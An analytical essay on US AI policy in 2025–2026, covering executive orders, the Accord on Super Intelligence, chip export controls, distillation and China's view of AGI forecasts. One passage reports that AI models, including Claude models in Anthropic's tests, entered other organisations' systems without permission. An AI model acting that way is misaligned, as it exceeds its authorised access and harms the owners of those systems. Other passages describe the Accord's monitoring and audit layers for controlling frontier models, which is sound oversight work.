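A more immediate cause of Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was that new AI models had become better at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair the flaws and the hackers who exploit them. One such model was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had not released to the public. The administration had earlier stalled its release, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said that another 150 organisations in 15 countries would get access to Mythos to strengthen their defences, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

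The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a scheme that is voluntary for companies. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Trump stated that the scheme did not authorise compulsory licensing.

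Most of the order's other measures concern ordinary computer security. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

Trump mentioned neither AGI nor China by name in the order, although he referred to theft by "adversaries" and to American dominance in AI. The scheme covers models based on their measured ability to hack, so the same model would qualify whether AGI was one year away or twenty. The deadlines run for 30 or 60 days from the signing and aren't tied to 2027, which suggests that officials were worried about attacks that could happen soon. Officials would worry about an AI that could find holes in a bank's software even if they had never heard of AGI, so the forecasts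 aren't needed to explain the order, though they may have made officials readier to listen.

Lobbying better explains why the order is weak than why it exists. Trump had postponed an earlier version in May. Drafts had provided for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Politico, quoted by Semafor, called the reduction to 30 days "the AI industry's latest victory" in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order begins with the administration's record of removing AI rules, including a December 2025 order against differing state laws.

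### Trump rejects a slowdown

The September 2026 calls for a slowdown were a better test of the executives' influence. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the executives were asking for help in controlling powerful AI as well as predicting it.

Trump publicly rejected the idea for days. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he played down the need for safety checks and suggested to reporters that he didn't want to fall behind China. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the country had one, Scribner reported. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

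Trump called Amodei someone "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". When Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage, Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected more carefully, saying that Amodei and Altman could control the pace themselves without a regulatory framework.

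None of this shows when Trump expects AGI to arrive. He may think it is far away and that the warnings are exaggerated. Or he may think that AI will soon determine which country dominates the world, and that slowing down would be madness. His slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", fits the second belief, but he could say the same about any industry he wanted the United States to lead.

If the president does believe that AI will be decisive, the companies are partly responsible. They had spent two years telling Washington that the United States must stay ahead of China. Amodei's case for a slowdown kept that premise and added that whoever was ahead might lose control of their AI. A president could easily accept the older argument for winning and ignore the newer warning to slow down.

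### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Fifteen days after declaring himself the only guardrail AI needed, Trump signed a document that called for several more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, also carries the signatures of Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

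1. Each company monitors what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

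The promise about hacking suggests that recent AI safety incidents were the most likely cause of the Accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Because the Accord is based on things that AI systems had already done, a signatory could support it while believing that AGI was decades away.

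Amodei's warnings may still have affected the Accord's contents. He had asked for outside evaluators 17 days earlier, and the Accord includes them. But it contains no speed limit and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership.

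On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the order was not an official forecast of superintelligence. Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he chose the replacement after an online poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured it over "superior intelligence". He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in. Because of the order, the many mentions of superintelligence in government documents from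 the autumn of 2026 will be almost no evidence of what officials expected.

The Accord didn't lead Trump to accept an international slowdown. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported his refusal on 2 October. A week earlier, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

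### Lobbying, growth and China

| Step | Main basis | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Rivalry with China | Nothing, because the commission only advises Congress |
| Buchanan's interview, March 2025 | Highly capable AI by about 2029 | Nothing, because he had left office |
| Vance's remarks, May 2025 | Rivalry with China | Nothing |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Rivalry and economic growth | Recommended nearly a hundred federal actions |
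| Order on early access, June 2026 | Demonstrated hacking ability | Agencies had to create a scheme that companies could ignore |
| Rejection of a slowdown, September 2026 | Rivalry with China | Nothing new |
| Accord, September 2026 | Security incidents | Promises without legal force |

The recommendation and the two interviews mention AGI or a forecast of it most directly, but they required no one to act. The Action Plan and the June order directed the work of federal agencies, but neither depended on AGI arriving by a particular date. The influence of the executives' predictions is therefore easier to see in officials' statements than in government actions.

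Hostility to China explains the general direction of policy better than the forecasts do, and it came first. The commission had been studying the Chinese threat for more than twenty years before it recommended an AGI programme, and the chip controls began before ChatGPT was released. But hostility doesn't easily explain Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China some of its more advanced chips. A president whose main aim was to hold China back would be unlikely to allow those sales, and one who also expected AGI in 2027 would be even less likely to, since the chips would matter most then.

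Economic policy explains both the chip sales and the deregulation. Selling chips earns money, and fewer rules make it easier to build data centres. This explanation also fits Trump's anger at people who oppose data centres, but it explains less about the June order, which asked companies to let the government examine their best models before wider release.

The industry's lobbying seems to have shortened the period in the June order, and it may have kept both the order and the Accord voluntary. But by September the industry was divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported a slowdown, while Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, opposed one. Trump did not welcome a slowdown, which suggests that he was not simply doing what the leading AI companies wanted. His policy suited Nvidia better than it suited Anthropic, although he may have agreed with Huang without any persuasion.

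These explanations are partly connected to the forecasts. Lobbyists use the forecasts, as Anthropic did in March 2025, and the forecasts help AI companies raise money for data centres. The more the economy depends on that spending, the more a slowdown would hurt a president. The executives could therefore have made Trump less willing to slow down even if he never believed their dates. No one has measured this effect, and private briefings may have mattered more than the public record suggests.

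The administration asked the most of AI companies after their models had proved able to find software flaws or break into other systems. Responding to demonstrated abilities is sensible for software flaws, which engineers can often repair once a model has found them, but it is riskier for recursive self-improvement. If Amodei is right that AI could soon advance faster than people can control it, the demonstration that persuades Washington might come too late for a 30-day review to help.

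## Whether export controls make sense on a short timeline

Washington can test a model after a company has built it, but it has to limit chip sales long before AGI arrives, because buyers can keep using the chips they already own. The limits eventually lose their effect, when buyers learn to make good chips themselves. A control that would be decisive if AGI came in 2028 could therefore be useless, or even counterproductive, if it came in 2036.

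### What Washington decided, and the reasons it gave

The first controls followed a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. It now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips because so much else depended on them, including new military and intelligence capabilities. He thought computing would be especially important "over the coming decade" and did not mention AGI.

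Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the rules covered chips "critical for military advantage". The department tightened the rules in October 2023, banning the H800, an Nvidia chip the first version had allowed. The original rules came before any of Amodei's forecasts.

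In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. It called this the "diffusion" rule, after the spread of chips and models between countries. The stated aim, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions buy what they needed. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal it, saying it would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

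Trump's policy on direct chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export limits, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration let sales resume three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

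In December Trump agreed to sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Its default had been to refuse such sales, and now it would judge them case by case. Exporters had to show that the sales would not make American customers wait longer for chips, and they could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States. The bureau said the change would ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but that reason could equally have justified refusing the sales.

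China then turned most of the chips away. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but required the two companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the third quarter. It announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the chips there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

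The day before, the administration had also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. These companies could not buy the best American chips, even for use abroad, but they could rent them from someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any overseas data centre that sells a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. It formally removes the diffusion rule, which no one had enforced. The bureau wrote that rented chips could help rivals train models for weapons design and cyber-espionage.

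A scandal probably explains the timing of the November rule better than any forecast. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In these cases, which span four years, officials defended their decisions on chips by citing military advantage, American leadership and Chinese dependence, but not an expected date for AGI.

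### Amodei's argument from the date

Amodei gave the date in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. The Chinese company had just released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17%. Limiting chip sales seemed pointless if good models needed so few chips.

Amodei answered that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. By his estimate, DeepSeek's underlying model matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with that trend. Companies put the savings into training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed this was a third to a half as many chips as a major American company had.

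Amodei's case for the controls depended on timing. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several American companies would have that many chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would pull ahead because it could direct more of its talent, money and industry to military uses. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He concluded that well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in determining which of these outcomes occurred.

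Several of his supporting claims are much more likely to hold over two years than over ten. He wrote that China's own chips would not be able to compete "any time soon". He also argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. A smuggling network that moved 100,000 chips a year would be a minor problem if AGI were two years away, but over ten years it would deliver a million.

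Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, took the argument to the Senate on 2 December 2025. Brookings' *Global China* (2022) lists him as the White House's senior director for technology and national security in September 2022, just before the first controls. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) repeated Sullivan's phrase about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" and added a timeline. He told the senators that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. That deadline is looser than the one Anthropic had given the White House in March, which was late 2026 or early 2027.

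Chhabra argued that compute was the only important input in which China was well behind. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it had plenty of researchers and a manufacturing base more than twice the size of America's. He therefore called chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He asked the administration not to sell H200s to China and to close the loopholes for chipmaking equipment and rented computing power.

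Six days later Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nvidia is one of Anthropic's major investors, so he was criticising a company whose support Anthropic had reason to keep.

### Two years or ten

The effect of an export control depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a control starts to constrain its target L years after a government imposes it, when the target can no longer rely on its stockpile of chips. It stops constraining the target after S years, when the target makes enough good chips of its own. If AGI arrives after T years, the control affects who gets it only if T lies between L and S.

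| New control | Starts to bite (L) | Loses force (S) | If AGI arrives in 2 years | If AGI arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | 1 year | 7 years | It matters | Too late, because China makes its own chips |
| Ban on chipmaking tools | 3 years | 12 years | Too early, because China's factories still run on old tools | It matters |

A ban on chip sales suits a short timeline better than a ban on chipmaking tools, which suits a long one. Chhabra called chipmaking equipment America's "most durable leverage", since a country can stockpile or smuggle chips but has great difficulty learning to make the machines. Some measures fit this division less neatly. Ending repairs and spare parts for machines China already owns, for example, could reduce its output within months.

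The American controls on chips and tools began in October 2022, so they have had four years to take effect. With the invented numbers, the chip ban would matter if AGI arrived between October 2023 and October 2029, and the tool ban would matter if it arrived between October 2025 and October 2034. The leading American executives' dates, 2027 to 2029, fall within both periods. But if China needed only five years to make enough good chips, the chip ban would stop mattering in October 2027, and a delay of a few months in AGI could make the ban useless.

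Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so an official considering a new ban on chip sales has to estimate the chance that it arrives while the ban would matter, which is after the first year but within seven. In February 2026 Amodei put about 50% on powerful AI within three years and 90% within ten. If we spread the first 50 points evenly over three years and the remaining 40 over the next seven, the chance that it arrives in that window is about 56%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who used a stricter definition of AGI, gave it only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so on their forecast the chance that the ban would matter is below 20%.

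The expected date of AGI also affects how strong the objections to export controls are. The most common objection is that a ban pushes China to build its own chip industry. That hardly matters if AGI is two years away, because no country can build such an industry so quickly, but over ten years it could be the strongest objection. The objection about lost sales also gets stronger over a longer period, since Nvidia can more easily go without Chinese customers for two years than let a competitor grow by serving them.

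Other objections get weaker as the timeline gets longer. Stockpiled chips can meet China's needs for two years but not ten, because they wear out and newer chips make them obsolete. Loopholes also matter more when time is short. Washington took more than four years to restrict rented chips, and its 90-day grace period for existing providers ends in mid-February 2027. If powerful AI arrives at the early end of Amodei's range, the restriction on those providers will have come too late.

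A ban could even backfire on a long timeline. Suppose China would take 12 years to make its own chips if it could buy American ones freely, but only seven if it couldn't. If AGI is ten years away, a ban today means that China will have its own supply by the time AGI arrives. If Washington instead kept selling and imposed the ban in year eight, the ban would start to hurt China in year nine, while it still depended on American chips. But that plan requires officials to know years ahead when AGI will arrive, and China to keep buying without stockpiling or preparing for a ban.

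### How far behind China is

The available estimates agree that China has far less computing power than the United States, but they differ on the size of the gap. Chhabra, citing testimony by Commerce officials, said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many, which together imply a gap of about 400 times. An estimate in Anthropic's May 2026 paper puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's, which implies a gap of 25 times. The comparisons cover different years and companies, and not every American chip is as capable as the best, but the two figures are too far apart for both to be a good guide to the gap.

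China also has more computing power than its own chip factories can supply, because its companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the American advantage in available computing power at about 11 to 1, and even that estimate assumes Washington tightens its restrictions.

| Measure | Estimate | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best chips | American ones about 4 times as capable | Dec 2025 | Chhabra |
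| Number of AI chips made | About 100 times as many American-designed ones | Dec 2025 | Chhabra |
| Huawei's output of computing power | 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, 2% in 2027 | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Computing power available for AI | About 11 times as much in the US, with tighter controls | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek's model against American ones | 7 to 10 months behind | Jan 2025 | Amodei |
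| Best Chinese models against the best American ones | At least several months behind | May 2026 | Anthropic |

Anthropic or its staff, who want tighter controls, brought all of these figures into the public debate, although some originally came from officials or outside researchers. The last two rows are the least favourable to Anthropic's case, because the gap between the models does not seem to have grown between January 2025 and May 2026, while the controls were in force.

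Amodei's own figures help in estimating how much time an 11-fold advantage in computing power might gain. Suppose a Chinese company has one eleventh of the computing power that an American company uses to reach AGI. If the amount needed then falls fourfold a year, to a quarter after one year and a sixteenth after two, the Chinese company would reach AGI about 21 months after the American one. If its computing power also grew fourfold a year, it would take only about 10 months.

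Only the first answer falls within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Controls would therefore have to slow the growth of China's computing power as well as keep it below America's. The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies improve their methods as fast as American companies do. They might not, since testing new methods also takes chips, as Anthropic points out.

The actual gap is shorter than this arithmetic suggests it could be, partly because of chips from abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. Amodei's DeepSeek figures imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so those servers would contain at most 125,000 chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that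 Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some of those chips may have gone to China.

So far this fits Amodei's view that smuggling can supply many thousands of chips but not millions. His 2025 essay did not discuss renting, which Chinese companies did not need to hide. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation and which the United States has never let Nvidia sell to China.

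This evidence may mean that the controls failed, since Chinese companies got the chips anyway and stayed close. It may also mean that the controls partly worked, and that the gap would have disappeared without them. Chhabra took the second view when he asked where the United States would be without the controls. No one can observe what would have happened, but some Chinese executives have named the shortage of computing power as a main constraint on their progress, according to Anthropic. The November rule will be a better test. If renting was the main loophole and the bureau refuses most licences, the gap should start to widen during 2027.

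### Copying the models

Chinese companies can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models. A developer sends a stronger model thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the computing power that went into the stronger model without paying for it.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They say the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024, and had used networks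 of resellers to get around bans on Chinese users. The agencies concluded that copying had made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper.

Billions of tokens is a small amount for AI training. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion. Distillation therefore can't replace the first stage of training, which takes the most data, but it can help greatly in the later stages, where a few good examples of reasoning or coding are more useful than a lot of ordinary text. A company still needs many chips to train a model good enough to learn from those examples, so Anthropic argues that stricter chip controls would also make distillation less effective.

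The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy may be too strong. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese developers were using American outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the chip controls (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). One American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The six companies also employ capable researchers, and Amodei himself credited DeepSeek with genuine innovations.

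Distillation weakens the case for chip controls most on a short timeline, because it is fast and could reduce a 21-month lead to several months just when the lead was supposed to be decisive. But rivals can distil only a model they can query. If an American company built AGI and kept it for internal use, they would have to wait until the company released the system or someone stole it. American companies can also change the length of the delay in ways that chip controls can't, by choosing when to release their models and how carefully to check their customers.

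### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang spent years arguing against the controls. In April 2026 he told Patel that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News. The case for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching hard. Sales to China also pay for research on the next generation of chips. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets the customers, the money and the experience, and may eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries.

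The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia says other customers are waiting for its newest chips. As long as they are, losing Chinese sales will cost Nvidia little, and every chip that goes to China is one that an American company could have bought. If the AI boom ended, the lost sales would cost Nvidia much more.

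Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on a chip industry before the controls began, and Chhabra argues that Beijing will never accept lasting dependence on American technology. Beijing's response to the H200 supports them, since it refused most of the chips when the United States offered them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing preferred to create demand for Chinese chips. A government that turns down better chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to give up that industry because Nvidia is willing to sell. The refusal also suggests that permitting H200 sales did less harm than Amodei feared. At $20,000 each, third-quarter sales would come to about 120,000 chips, far fewer than the millions he worried about.

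Huang's argument is strongest for someone who expects AGI late or not at all. The benefits of keeping China dependent on American chips would build up over many years, but chips sold today could be training Chinese models within months. If AGI is coming in 2028, selling chips now would help China when that help matters most, in return for influence the United States might never get to use.

An official who is unsure when AGI will arrive has to weigh two mistakes that are hard to undo. Washington can't recall chips once it has let companies sell them to China. It could lift an unnecessary ban, but Huawei would keep the factories and customers it had gained in the meantime. Controls on chipmaking tools carry less of this risk, because they limit China's computing power and also slow the growth of its chip industry. The tool controls already in place would be useful whether AGI arrived in two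 years or ten, so the case for keeping them depends much less on whether Amodei is right about the date.

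## How Beijing and other governments read the predictions

When Washington offered to let China buy H200 chips in 2026, Beijing rejected most of them. A government that expected AGI in 2027 and meant to build it first would probably have taken every chip it could get. But American arguments for racing usually assume that China thinks this way. If it doesn't, the United States could slow down with less risk of losing its lead.

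China's leaders could expect AGI soon but fear it and not race to build it, or they could doubt it completely and still want China to lead the world in AI. Outsiders can't read the minutes of the Politburo, the small group that runs the Communist Party, so they have to judge from what companies say, what the state funds and what officials publish. Some of this evidence is much more reliable than the rest.

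### What the companies want

The best evidence for a Chinese race to AGI comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, both say that AGI is their goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors much the same at a closed meeting in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson (2026) cites in *How China Thinks About AI*. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

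Some of these companies also hope that AI will soon build its own successors. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier for thinking so. He said that they see themselves as fast followers, and that they expect American companies to do the hard work on alignment and security and plan to build on the results. This approach gives them good reason to stay close to the American companies but less reason to reach AGI first.

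Chinese researchers also tend to imagine a different kind of AGI. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who writes that they expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden leap in software. Qian suspects that each country pictures the AGI it is best equipped to build, since China makes plenty of robots but is short of chips, and the United States has the opposite problem. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to be coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A Chinese executive who promises AGI may therefore mean a machine that makes factories and offices far more productive, whereas the American argument for racing depends on one that could disarm a rival.

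Chinese executives have the same reasons as American ones to promise AGI, since the promise attracts investors and researchers. Liang's remarks are a little more credible because he didn't expect the public to hear them, but he was still talking to investors.

A blog post from September 2026 by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, is better evidence of sincere belief, because he had nothing obvious to gain by writing it. Liu writes the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He kept working because other companies would develop their models whatever he did. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). But the arms race he describes in this passage is between companies.

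None of these statements shows what the Chinese government believes. Chinese companies depend on the state more than American ones do, but the H200 sales suggest that the companies and the state can want different things, since ByteDance and Tencent wanted the American chips more than Beijing did.

### What the state pays for

State spending is harder to fake than public statements. In May 2024 the Chinese government and several state-owned banks set up the third phase of a national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). For years the government has also encouraged companies to build data centres in the west, where electricity is plentiful, to serve cities in the east.

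China would have reason to spend this money even if it didn't believe in AGI. It also needs chips for phones, cars and weapons, and the American export controls are reason enough to want its own supply. The fund's entire capital, which has to last for years, is less than a sixth of what Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together investing in a single year. The comparison is rough, because China has other funds and its companies invest too, but the spending doesn't look like a crash programme.

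The Chinese government's main AI policy is about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI Plus" plan, short for AI plus manufacturing, AI plus scientific research and so on. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that it was China's biggest AI policy in recent years. The plan calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Anthropic had told the White House to expect a "country of geniuses" by early 2027, the same year as the plan's first adoption target. The plan's approach is close to Ding's view that power goes to the countries that use a technology best.

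Xi Jinping's speeches have a similar emphasis. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI development to focus on applications. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he compared AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day. He wanted the horse to run both fast and steadily, according to a Xinhua commentary (2026). Xi also raised deeper questions, such as how humans should get along with machines that have begun to think. But his offers to other countries were practical, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

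China's leaders have heard of AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI. In January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligent AI* (2026), a dialogue with an AI researcher in which the paper's commentator said that people discuss AGI with enthusiasm. The American forecasts also circulate in China. *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (2026), a column on the popular financial website Sina Finance, retells Aschenbrenner's argument and concludes that AGI is likely before 2030.

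According to Sheehan, China's leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but they judge new evidence about it "without the conclusion in mind". Americans, by contrast, treat every safety incident and solved mathematics problem as a sign of whether AGI is close. Sheehan added that the difference doesn't make the Americans wrong.

### How far to trust this evidence

The AI Plus plan probably deserves more weight than anything Xi or the companies have said, because ministries and provinces have to carry it out. It shows what the government wants officials to do, but not what Xi privately expects. His speeches set the general direction, but foreign guests attended the one in July, and a government racing for superintelligence would be very unlikely to announce it there.

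China's inaction is also evidence of how it reads the predictions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their leading models, according to Zhou Li's Chinese commentary *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026). Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent test. If Beijing thought such models were about to give their owner a decisive advantage, it would presumably stop companies from giving them away. But a government that wanted to catch up might also allow their release, because a follower gives up less than a leader by publishing its models, and cheap open models take customers from American companies.

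China could have a secret AGI project, but it would need a very large number of chips, and China has few to spare. Unless the project stayed small, it would take computing power from the companies keeping China close to the frontier, and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for its data centres. The lack of any public sign is therefore better evidence against such a project than it would be against a weapon that a few scientists could build in an ordinary laboratory.

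Beijing's refusal of the H200s is the strongest piece of evidence that it isn't in a hurry, because refusing them meant giving up computing power. It isn't conclusive, since Chinese officials may have feared that the chips contained hidden weaknesses, or thought that their companies could rent enough computing power abroad, which was still fairly easy until November.

On balance, China's leaders seem determined to make their country a leader in AI but don't seem to have based their policy on AGI arriving soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage that the *Triple Risk* paper quotes, calling the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim fits the Chinese government's public record, but it fits the companies less well. Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as a goal, although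 he was talking about products, not world domination.

### "Fear-mongering"

Beijing dismissed the warnings when calls for a slowdown came in September 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei proposed pacing AI development, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering". He said it would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", Forlini reported. The commerce ministry was also dismissive.

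Many people in China took the proposal as an attempt to protect the American lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare opportunity to shift technological power in China's favour. Chen said China would set its own pace and didn't need America's permission. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought it convenient that the call came when the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. Some researchers were just as suspicious. In his post the day after Amodei's essay, Liu wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He thought the best AI should be cheap and open to everyone.

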